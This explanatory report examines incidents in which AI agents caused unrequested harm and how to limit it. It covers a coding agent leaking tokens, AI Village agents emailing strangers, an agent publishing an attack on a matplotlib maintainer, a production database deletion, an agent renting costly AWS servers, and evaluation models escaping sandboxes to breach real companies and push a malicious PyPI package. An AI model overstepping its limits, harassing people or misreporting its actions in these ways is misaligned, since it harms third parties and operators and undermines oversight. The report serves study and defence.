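The case closest to the newsletter test comes from a user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, neyzo (2026) describes asking the agent for a small repair to a program that posts listings to Telegram. The agent was supposed to fix some garbled text, change three button labels and add tests, while keeping production paused and sending any test message only to one internal address.

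According to neyzo, the agent wrote scripts that nobody had asked for, including `canary.py` and `test_bots.py`. It read the project's .env file, printed the Telegram bots' secret tokens in the terminal, and used them to make real requests to Telegram. It also tried to send messages to several chats. The user had set Antigravity to "Always Accept", so the agent could make these requests without waiting for approval.

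The post doesn't state whether any message arrived or how the user noticed, though the agent had printed the tokens in plain view. The user stopped the session, left production paused, kept the code changes for review and started replacing the exposed tokens.

All of this comes from one user's account, which dates the incident to about 2 August 2026. Another forum member pointed out that this date was still a week away. A wrong system clock or a typing error could explain that. Someone replying on the forum's behalf tried a similar setup, could not reproduce the behaviour, and asked for the prompt and a log. The failed attempt is weak evidence against the account, because the person had neither the original prompt nor the project, and an agent may act differently from one run to the next. However, neyzo offered a log without attaching one, so outsiders cannot check the account.

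### Emails from the AI Village

In AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, several agents, each with a computer and a Google account, pursue a goal in public. From 22 to 26 December 2025, the goal was "Do random acts of kindness". AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own page, reports that the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to developers and educators.

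One email went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the episode from the logs that the project's website loads. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 looked up one of Pike's code changes on the code-hosting site GitHub and added ".patch" to the page's web address. This revealed his email address. The agent then opened Gmail in a browser and filled in the message form over several short sessions, using a command-line tool that imitates a keyboard and mouse. After sending the email, it checked that the number of messages in the Sent folder had gone from 58 to 59.

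The agent used simulated typing and clicks rather than a mail API, so monitoring for mail API calls would not have detected its actions. It used its own Google login, which the project had given it to attempt real-world tasks.

The project learned of the problem from the recipients. AI Digest mentions complaints from the programmers Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, and Pike wrote on Bluesky that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. Nobody could take the emails back. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, told the agents to stop sending unsolicited mail and added this instruction to their prompt. Willison at first thought disabling the accounts would be better, but then realised that an agent with an unrestricted computer could register for free webmail elsewhere.

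The agents had emailed strangers before. Willison quotes the project's blog as saying they "sent about 300 emails" to charities and game journalists in two weeks. The current text of AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* says instead that they attempted to send them. Only a few dozen emails reached anybody, because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

### The post about a matplotlib maintainer

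In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal because he and his colleagues had reserved the task for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

The agent's operator had instead told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work, according to an anonymous statement from the operator. Shambaugh published the statement in a later post, which the AI Incident Database reprints under the title *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

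The agent, Rathbun, published the commands in a log, *Two Hours of War* (2026). Rathbun looked up Shambaugh's profile and past contributions with `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, and published the post with `git push`. It then used `gh pr comment` to put a link under the closed proposal. The first link had the wrong address, so it deleted the comment and posted another. A coding agent may need any of these commands for ordinary work.

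The agent used its own GitHub account. The operator had put it on an isolated virtual machine with separate accounts to keep it from leaking the operator's personal data, a setup that protected the operator but not Shambaugh.

Shambaugh would have noticed quickly, since the comment addressed him by username. The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online, and other people had already reacted to it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica ran an article about the affair that quoted things he had never written, then withdrew it and admitted that an AI had made up the quotations. Trofimov and Novikov would call these reactions phantoms, because removing the original post would not have removed them.

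It is less certain that nobody directed the agent. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. The operator's statement does include the clause "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but this comes between two denials, so a "not" is probably missing. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. His evidence for the first includes 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that followed each other faster than a person could have researched and written them. But the operator is anonymous, waited six days to come forward and could have invented the whole statement.

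The agent's personality file, which the operator also released, includes the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The agent could edit the file, and the operator does not know when those lines were added. Shambaugh thinks the most likely explanation is that the operator wrote some lines and the agent wrote others.

### Who was responsible

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. He writes that Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems, and that he had also put explicit safety rules in his project. He answers the objection that he should have used a better model by saying he was already running Anthropic's flagship. He complains that Railway's API deleted a production volume without asking for confirmation, that a token for managing domains could do this, and that the backups were in the same volume. He considers Railway's failures worse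 because they affect every customer.

Railway accepts part of this. Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job needed, although narrower tokens existed. He also points out that the API treated the request like any other from an authenticated script. Railway has since changed the API to delay deletions by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

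Many readers blamed Crane. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that users on X thought he was as much at fault as the two companies, because he had given critical work to a kind of software known to depart from its instructions. In sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's forum, someone replied that other customers would be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did".

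An earlier incident supports Crane's complaint about the API. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer was trying to repair a database with two conflicting volumes and used `volumeDelete` on the wrong one. The customer's post, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), is in the first person and mentions no agent, so a person can apparently make the same mistake. Railway had heard about the incident, because an employee replied in a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation said.

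The documentation's warning about what the call would do also counts against Crane. He proposes requiring a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, but his first example, typing the volume's name, would not work because a script can send a name as easily as an identifier. His other examples, such as a text message to a person, would be harder for an agent to get past, provided it cannot read that person's messages.

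The parties agree on most of the events, and much of their argument is about blame. The agent chose to delete something, it had access to a powerful token, and the API carried out the deletion immediately. If any one of these had been different, PocketOS would probably have kept its database that Friday. Crane's criticism of Railway and his critics' point about the file can therefore both be right.

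Other operators have judged themselves more harshly. Fortune (2026) reports that Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when the agent destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on his new laptop had led the automation to treat the live system as safe to clean up. He recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support, and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and execute the changes.

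The operators of the AI Village and of MJ Rathbun made open-ended requests and can't point to an instruction that their agents disobeyed. Sending an email is a natural way to be kind to a stranger, so one could argue that the request implied those emails under the definition used here. Binksmith says the project had not really thought about outgoing mail until then, because the agents had sent little of it. Willison objects that the project let agents contact strangers without a human reading the messages first. He also criticises the signature "Claude Opus 4.5", which led some people to blame Anthropic for an experiment it had no part in.

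Shambaugh argues that for the victim it makes little difference whether a human ordered an attack, since harassment becomes easy and hard to trace in both cases. One reader disagreed in the comments under his post, writing that if people stop asking who gave the order, anyone can pass off deliberate behaviour as a malfunction. The reader is right at least when it comes to deciding what to fix, because a limit on unrequested actions would not stop an attack that an operator requested.

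### What a case report can establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that a side effect can happen in a particular way. The PocketOS case is strong evidence that an agent can find a token left for another purpose and use it to delete a live database, because Crane and Railway agree on the call, the token and the result even though they had opposite interests. The other cases vary in how much outsiders can check.

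| Case | What outsiders can check or the other side confirms | What rests on one party's word |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The call, the token's access, the deletion | What Crane asked for, his project rules, the agent's later explanation |
| Antigravity | Nothing so far | Everything |
| AI Village | The goal, the agents' logs, Pike's copy of the email | How many of the December emails reached a person |
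| Matplotlib | The code proposal, the comments, the blog posts | What the operator told the agent |

Case reports can't show how often agents cause these side effects, however many are collected. Estimating the rate would also require counting the times an agent avoided one, for example by stopping to ask when it found a mismatched credential in staging, and people rarely report those.

The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Crane wrote for a large audience and invited reporters to contact him. The AI Village agents sent hundreds of emails in December, but the public complaints that made news came from a handful of well-known programmers. Most recipients presumably just deleted the message, and an operator without public logs might never have heard about it. Counting attempts, on the other hand, can overstate the effects, since most of the 300 earlier emails went to addresses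 that did not exist. Counting press articles is also unreliable, because many of those about PocketOS retell Crane's post.

A case report also has no comparison group. Crane takes the deletion as evidence that even the best model with explicit rules is unsafe, but he can't know what a different model or a tired contractor would have done with the same token. The comparison with a contractor is fair, given the case of the customer on 13 April.

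### Why a confession is not evidence of reasons

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent answered that it had guessed, without checking, that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a written confession and presents it as proof of what went wrong. During a freeze on all changes in July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using. According to Fortune (2025), that agent too "admitted" its fault when questioned.

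A language model answers a question like Crane's as it answers any other, by producing a plausible continuation of the text it is given. Here the text included the safety rules, the deletion command and a question from an owner who had just lost his database. An apology that lists the rules and admits to breaking them is a likely continuation, whatever led to the command. The session records the words and commands but not the computation that selected one command over another, so the model cannot look up its reasons. A second model given the same transcript and told that it had deleted the database would probably write a similar confession.

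The wording of the confession fits this explanation. In it, the agent quotes an instruction never to guess and a rule against running destructive commands in git, the version-control program, unless the user asks for them. The deletion did not involve git, but the agent stretched the rule to cover it. That is reasonable as a moral judgement but does not explain how the agent came to run the command. Gizmodo connects the tone of the confession to the obsequiousness of chatbots. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises treating the details with caution, since some of them come from the chatbot.

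Agents can be wrong even about simpler facts, such as what they have already done. AI Village describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had sent outreach emails and set up pages for its online shop, until a fan wrote to say that none of this had happened. Another agent, running OpenAI's o3, often invented placeholder details and later treated them as real. The project attributes this to memory compression, which tends to remove the note saying the details were invented. The project did not find any agent stating an intention to lie.

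Text that the agent produced before the deletion, including any reasoning it wrote out and the list of files it opened, would be better evidence because Crane's question could not have influenced it. Even written reasoning may leave out what determined the choice. Crane's post contains the command and the confession, but none of the reasoning that came before the command.

The same caution applies to MJ Rathbun's log. Anyone can check its commands against the public record on GitHub. The log is weaker evidence of the agent's motives, because the agent wrote it under a personality file with instructions to have strong opinions and never back down. Those instructions would produce talk about fighting back whether or not anything of the kind led to the post.

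An agent's confession can still help investigators decide what to look into. The agent wrote that it had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume it deleted. Railway's records could show whether the two environments shared it.

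## Case reports: runaway spending on paid APIs and cloud resources

An agent can also run up an unintended bill. Suppose the owner of the newsletter shop asks an agent to translate the newsletter and test it on a new server. Her model provider charges for tokens (the word fragments that the model reads and writes), a translation service charges for each request the agent's script sends, and a cloud provider charges for the server by the hour.

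A token limit covers only the model provider's bill. The harness can keep a running total because each model reply includes the number of tokens used, but the script's requests to the translation service use a different key and aren't included in that total. The command that creates the server is one line of text, so it costs a fraction of a cent in tokens, however large the server is.

Stopping the agent ends only the token charges. A script it left running in the background may keep calling the translation service, and the server rental continues.

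### The DN42 scan

DN42 is a hobby network whose members practise internet routing over private connections. Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, reports that an account called JertLinc3522 posted a request to the network's administrators on 9 May 2026. The account introduced itself as a friendly AI agent whose user wanted it to join DN42 and index the network. Its instructions prevented it from writing code in git repositories, so it asked an administrator to make the registry entries for it. It also mentioned a deadline the following week, when the AWS key its user had given it would expire.

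The maintainers pointed the agent to the registration guide and told it to ask its owner for permission. According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of Lan Tian's post, the owner agreed, and the agent then proposed scanning the network every hour at a combined 100 gigabits per second. Scans are common on DN42, but Lan Tian writes that members usually announce them first, let others opt out and keep the rate reasonable. Many members run small rented servers with connections of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second, which the proposed scan would have overloaded.

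InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that the agent had already rented five m8g.12xlarge servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit connection, plus load balancers and Lambda functions (code that AWS runs on demand). The community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

The agent proposed scanning a block of about $2^{120}$ addresses, which even the large cluster could not have done. At 100 gigabits per second and 100 bytes per probe, the cluster could send 125 million probes a second. At that rate, scanning a single standard subnet of $2^{64}$ addresses would take about 4,700 years, and the block contains $2^{56}$ such subnets. One member's rough estimate in the chat was lower, at around a thousand years per subnet, but that is still far too long for the scan to be feasible.

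While the maintainers discussed the proposal, the agent reminded them that its servers were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". Lan Tian describes a silent consensus that then formed in the chat to waste the agent's tokens and AWS resources. Some members gave it long calculations and sent it to a page of generated nonsense, so they may have deliberately run up part of the bill.

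The operator stopped the agent after about a day, when several charges had appeared on their credit card. About an hour later, an email to the DN42 mailing list gave the AWS bill as $6,531.30 and requested donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The members declined to donate. The operator later said that AWS had reduced the charge to $1,894. They explained that the agent had repeatedly deployed the same CloudFormation template, a file that describes cloud resources for AWS to create.

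The agent asked for the permission it needed to write one registry entry, but its AWS key let it order any servers without similar permission.

### What the five servers account for

An m8g.12xlarge costs about $2.15 an hour at AWS's standard price in its main US region, so five cost about $259 for a full day. The reported bill comes to $272 an hour if spread over 24 hours, so about $6,270 of it, or 96%, must have come from something else. Lan Tian doesn't name the region, and members guessed Singapore, where prices are higher. But even at one and a half times the US price, the five servers would have cost less than $400.

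The operator blamed the bill on duplicates. Servers alone would account for the total only if the agent had run about 25 copies of the cluster all day, or some 6,000 virtual processors. AWS limits how many virtual processors an account can run at once in each region, and the limit for new accounts is usually far below 6,000. One member mentioned "30 aws servers" when refusing to donate. Thirty servers would have cost about $1,550 a day, which leaves three quarters of the bill unexplained.

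Charges for outgoing traffic could quickly account for the gap. AWS charges around 9 cents per gigabyte sent to the internet, so one server sending at 20 gigabits per second would add about $800 an hour. One heading in Lan Tian's post is "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" ("egress" means outgoing), so the members evidently had this charge in mind. But the operator was still asking them to accept the agent's proposal after shutting it down, which suggests that the cluster never joined DN42 or scanned it. Confirming whether traffic charges explain the gap would require an itemised bill.

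The story about duplicates needs one more assumption. A template describes an end state, as *Automate High Availability in the cloud* explains, whereas a plain script that adds resources adds new ones on every run. Deploying an unchanged template twice under one name should therefore create nothing the second time. It creates a second cluster if the name changes, as in the second of these invented commands:

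```sh
aws cloudformation deploy --template-file scan.yaml --stack-name scanner
aws cloudformation deploy --template-file scan.yaml --stack-name "scanner-$(date +%s)"
```

The second command puts the current time in the stack name. The name works much like an idempotency key, so an agent that makes up a new name after each apparent failure loses its protection against creating duplicate stacks.

The amount is the least well-supported part of the case. Logan Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, notes that outsiders can't check the original request or the email, because the pages require a login or are missing from the public archive. Lan Tian's post also gives the amount as $6,531.10 in one place. The evidence for the bill is the word of an anonymous person who was asking for money, and one member had already suspected a scam after reading the agent's first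 message. There is better evidence for the cluster, although most of it is the agent's own description.

### A loop in generated code

In June 2026, a user of Google AI Studio's Build tool, an agent that writes web applications, reported an unexpected bill for calls to Gemini, Google's model. According to the user's post on Google's developer forum, *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code Generated by Google AI Studio*, the tool put a Gemini call inside a loop that never met its stopping condition. The user ran the code as generated, and it made many paid calls before they could stop it.

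The post doesn't include the code. A loop like this invented one would have the same fault:

```python
scenes = []
while len(scenes) < 10:
    reply = ask_model("Write the next scene as JSON")
    if is_valid(reply):
        scenes.append(reply)
```

If the replies keep failing the validity check, the list never reaches ten scenes and the loop keeps making paid calls, which at two calls a second comes to 7,200 an hour. Replacing the `while` with a loop of at most 20 attempts would cap the cost at 20 calls. This differs from the retries after a lost response because the service answers and charges correctly every time.

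All of this is the user's own claim. The user gives a support case number but no amount, and says Google's billing support declined to handle the dispute and sent them to the forum. A second post, *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code in Google AI Studio Build*, adds that the tool's display miscalculated the cost of the session. If so, a user watching the display would still have missed the charges. The fault is an ordinary programming error that people also make, which makes the report plausible but does not confirm it.

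### The $47,000 loop

Articles about agent costs often repeat the story of two agents that asked each other for help for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces it to a Medium post that the site Tech Startups covered in November 2025. Rapid Flow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names the post's writer as Teja Kusireddy, an engineer.

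ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises the original account and attributes it to GetOnStack, a company that was developing a platform for running agents with built-in cost limits. In this account, four agents researched market data together. One asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and neither had any way to end the exchange. ZenML warns that the story is also a product pitch.

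The weekly costs in the account add up to $25,658, a little over half of the reported $47,000. They were $127 in the first week, $891 in the second, $6,240 in the third and $18,400 in the fourth, by which time the team had found the loop. A first-person repost, Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, gives the same costs for the first and last weeks and says the system had cost $47,000 before the team shut it down, so later charges are an unlikely explanation for the difference.

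Later versions add details but no better evidence. Kelly calls the two agents Analyzer and Verifier and says that the loop ran for 264 hours, which is eleven days converted to hours. Both Kelly and freeCodeCamp's *How to Build a Production Safe Agent Loop* place the loop in November 2025, when the press picked up the story. But GetOnStack says the team spent six weeks building new infrastructure after the loop, so if its post describes finished work, the loop had ended by mid-October. Anhaia says the team learned of the loss from the monthly invoice, while Rapid Flow Automation says the team checked a dashboard.

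The story is technically plausible, since two agents can get stuck in this way. But its many retellings all trace back to one account by a company with a product to sell, so they add no independent support, and that account is inconsistent about the amount spent. The loop ran up a token bill, so an ordinary token limit would have stopped it, but such a limit would not have stopped the charges for the DN42 servers.

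A report of a smaller loss is easier to believe. AI Engineering's *Burned $1400 in an Hour* reports that a Cursor user lost $1,400 to a loop, and that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied publicly to confirm a full refund. The account is second-hand, but it describes a company accepting a claim against itself.

### Why billing alerts arrive late

Cloud providers record an order for a server long before they work out its cost. InfoQ reports that an order appears within minutes in CloudTrail, the AWS log of API calls, but its cost can take up to 24 hours to appear in the billing data. AWS Budgets, which sends cost alerts, reads the billing data. According to AWS documentation quoted by Kelly, budget information updates up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours after the previous update. AWS attributes this to the delay between using a resource and being billed for it.

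The loss before an alert arrives depends on how fast the agent spends. If $B$ is the threshold for the alert, $r$ the rate of spending and $d$ the delay, the operator has spent about

$$B + r\,d$$

when the message arrives.

With an alert threshold of $50 and the average DN42 rate of $272 an hour, a 12-hour delay in the alert brings the total to about $3,300. A 24-hour delay brings it to about $6,600, more than the whole reported bill, so the operator would have seen the card charges first. Kelly notes that the public record doesn't show whether the operator had set up an alert, so the case can't be counted as a failed alert.

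Budget alerts are more effective when spending is slower, because less money is spent before they arrive. *How My First Claude Code on AWS Bedrock Experiment Cost Me $8.43* describes a developer's use of Claude Code through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. The experiment cost $8.43 in a day, and the developer credits budget alerts with limiting the damage. At that rate, a 12-hour delay in an alert costs about $4.

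*An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* suggests, among other things, a scheduled job that reads the bill every hour and kills the agent if it is too high. Most of those checks would find the same figure as the one before, because checking more often does not shorten the delay in billing data. The job would also have to delete the agent's servers, which would keep running after the agent was killed.

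An alert on the request to create resources is much faster. InfoQ recommends alerts on RunInstances, the call that starts servers on AWS, and CreateStack, which deploys a template. An operator who reads the alert then learns about five large servers within minutes. An agent that runs overnight needs a limit that takes effect automatically.

### Which limits stop spending

Providers tend to use words such as "budget" and "limit" in their menus for very different settings. Some common settings only report spending, and several of those that stop spending count only one of the bills.

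| Limit | What it measures | What happens when the agent reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Budgets alert | Billed cost, hours late | AWS sends a message, and spending continues |
| AWS budget action | Billed cost, hours late | AWS can block new resources and stop servers or databases that the customer has chosen in advance, but other resources go on costing money |
| Google Cloud budget alert | Billed cost, also with a delay | By default, Google sends a message, and spending continues |
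| AWS service quota | Resources in use | AWS refuses the request |
| Policy on server types | Each request | AWS refuses the request |
| Prepaid API balance | Money left | The provider refuses further calls, unless automatic top-up is on |
| Gateway limit on model calls | Estimated cost of tokens | The gateway refuses further model calls |
| Limit per run in the harness | Turns, time or tokens in one run | The run ends |

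To stop spending on Google Cloud, a customer can write a program that receives the budget message and disconnects the project from its billing account. This shuts down every paid service in the project, and the program relies on the same delayed data.

The gateway in the table is a service such as Helicone, which sits between an application and its model. According to the documentation Kelly quotes, the customer can set a limit in requests or in cents, over a period of at least 60 seconds. The limit applies to "model provider API calls", so it doesn't cover an order for a server. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* recommends Claude Code's `--max-budget-usd` option to people whose agents have cloud access, but that option also counts only the agent's own model calls. The DN42 agent could have stayed within a budget of $5 and still rented the cluster.

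A spending limit's period matters as well as its amount. In the $1,400 case, Cursor enforced a monthly limit but no daily or per-task limit, according to AI Engineering, so a single loop could use up a month's allowance in an hour. Large companies have the same problem. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* reports that Amazon's engineers are building limits on what an internal project can spend before the invoice arrives.

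### Limits on the request

The most dependable limits don't use billing data at all. A provider can refuse an order for a server when it receives the order, because the request names the type of server and the account it belongs to. On AWS, the owner of an organisation's accounts can attach a service control policy, a rule that sets the most that anyone in an account may do. This one refuses every server except three small types:

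```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": {
      "ec2:InstanceType": ["t4g.nano", "t4g.micro", "t4g.small"]
    }
  }
}
```

AWS would have refused the DN42 agent's first m8g.12xlarge under this rule, but an agent could still run up a large bill by ordering many small servers. A service quota prevents this by capping the number of resources in an account. If the quota allows four servers at a time and the most expensive permitted type costs about 2 cents an hour, servers can't cost more than about $2 a day, even if the agent redeploys its template all night. The agent can still spend money on traffic, load balancers and Lambda functions unless those are restricted separately.

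Paid APIs are harder to limit in this way because each call looks like the one before. A separate key with a small prepaid balance prevents most overspending. The owner of the newsletter shop could give the translation script a key with $10 on it and turn off automatic top-up. The AI Studio loop would then have ended when the balance ran out and the provider refused further calls, though charges the provider was slow to deduct could have pushed spending past the balance.

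A limit per run is more precise, since it ends one task without affecting the others. freeCodeCamp's tutorial shows how to build a circuit breaker, code that ends an agent's loop when it exceeds a fixed limit, along with a ledger that records every turn. The limit has to cover everything the run starts, because if an agent opens a new session for each attempt, every session can stay within its limit while the total keeps growing.

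None of these limits removes a forgotten server. To do that, the operator can give each resource an expiry time and have a separate job delete expired resources. The job should run outside the agent's session, or it will end when the agent does. Setting each server to shut down after two hours is simpler but less reliable. The sample template in AWS's *Create a scaled and load-balanced application*, for instance, creates an Auto Scaling group, which would soon replace a server that shut down, and a load balancer, which would continue to cost money. Deleting the whole stack removes both.

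### Caps on live services

Many companies choose not to set hard caps because an automatic shutdown can cost far more than the overspending. A shop that hits its spending limit during a busy sale, for example, would rather pay the bill than lose its website. Kelly adds that reaching the cap on a shared key stops every program that uses it, even if only one is out of control.

Billing data can also be wrong. In July 2026, AWS showed some customers hugely inflated cost estimates for the month. According to NoCode.tech's *AI Infrastructure Is a House of Cards*, a developer who normally paid about $5 saw a forecast of $1.7 billion. The article argues that the main danger was that automatic budget actions could have shut down live services over charges that did not exist. It is an opinion piece describing a risk, but the risk follows from how budget actions work.

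InfoQ suggests running each agent in its own account, separate from the live service. The owner can then set strict limits on that account, and a false alarm or runaway loop stops only the agent's work. Separate accounts also make it clear which charges came from the agent. They do not help if the agent's job is to manage the live service. That agent has to order servers in the live account, where a quota low enough to stop a runaway template might also block the extra servers an online shop needs during a sale. The operator can leave some room in the quota and narrow what the agent's credentials allow, but a mistake may still cost as much as that room allows.

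## Incidents in laboratory tests and training runs that reached real systems

Professional testers have made a mistake similar to the one in the newsletter example, where an agent ran a test against a live system. Before releasing a model, AI developers check whether it can break into computer networks, normally using simulated ones. In a common format called capture the flag, the tester hides a piece of secret text (the flag) on one machine and tells the model to retrieve it by any method that works. If the simulation has an internet connection that the tester doesn't know about, the model can break into a real company while everyone thinks it is an exercise.

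### Closed tests with an open connection

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing security tests got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In response, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models broke into the live systems of three organisations in total.

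All six runs took place in test environments built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. In fact they had access, and the prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag.

In four of the runs, the made-up target company had the same name as a real web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic reported in a longer September assessment that the model had also deleted records.

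In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install software. The model expected the fictional company's computers to install the package. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. One of those systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into a security company's live database. Anthropic now believes all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to check them for malware. If so, the package probably never reached an ordinary programmer.

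In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

OpenAI's models also took Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of them exploited a real website because the fictional target's name matched a real domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the name clash affected several customers' models, and says the later disclosures refer to the same underlying issue as the first. Treating each announcement as a separate fault would therefore count some faults twice.

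Accounts differ on why the connection was open. Anthropic describes it both as a misconfiguration that neither company knew about and as a misunderstanding between them. A source quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says the tests had internet access to make them realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures. If the source is right, somebody opened the connection on purpose and the people who wrote the prompt did not know.

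### How a "simulated" target can be real

A prompt doesn't control where the network delivers a model's requests. Suppose an exercise tells an agent to break into a fictional bakery called Larkspur, whose server has a private address, and a real bakery owns a web domain with that name. When the private server doesn't respond, the agent looks up the name instead. The lookup would fail on a sealed network, but on a connected one it leads to the real bakery's website. The agent's next commands go there, and they may be the same ones it would have sent to the simulation.

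The real site would resemble a simulated one, because testers fill their simulations with realistic details. An agent whose prompt says it has no internet access can also reason that any machine it reaches must be part of the exercise. That reasoning is valid, but the premise that it has no internet access is false. In July, Anthropic explained the incidents in roughly this way and called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how far a model behaves as its developers intend).

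Six weeks later, in the September assessment, Anthropic withdrew part of this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. It now sees two faults in the models. One is "biased reasoning", in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is "recklessness", a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

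Part of the evidence comes from showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its commands, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so about 1% of the time during the incident. The comparison isn't quite fair because the copies saw each result without the preceding context, so they may have lacked the assurance that there was no internet.

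A second experiment avoids this problem. Anthropic's researchers restarted the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added evidence that the environment was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. The model gave up its original route to publishing the package only when the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

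Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack even though it wrote in its reasoning that the company was real rather than simulated. It assumed the company was a permitted target because it was reachable and had the right name. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

A clear statement of which systems were in scope might have helped, although its effect seems to fade. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The runs in these incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a statement at the start might have had little effect by the end.

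The research model tested at length whether the internet it had found was real, and concluded it was on a replica of the entire internet. It later reversed this conclusion and stopped. In most replays it kept going, so Anthropic thinks it may have stopped only by luck.

### The UK test with internet access switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, knew that its test had internet access but misjudged what the agents would do with it. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute allowed access so that agents could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity, to measure everything the models could do. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents were to attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not specify how the agents could use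 the internet.

AISI ran its challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, although it had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and to notify the users the agents had contacted.

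The share of runs affected is $10/122$, or 8.2%, but it varied greatly between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The overall figure would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often. Some runs also affected later ones. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. Sol's run might have gone differently without the token.

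Even a more reliable figure would not show how often this happens in ordinary use. AISI asked the agents to attack something, while most people ask a coding agent for a website or a bug fix. AISI also switched off classifiers that the public versions of these models include. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

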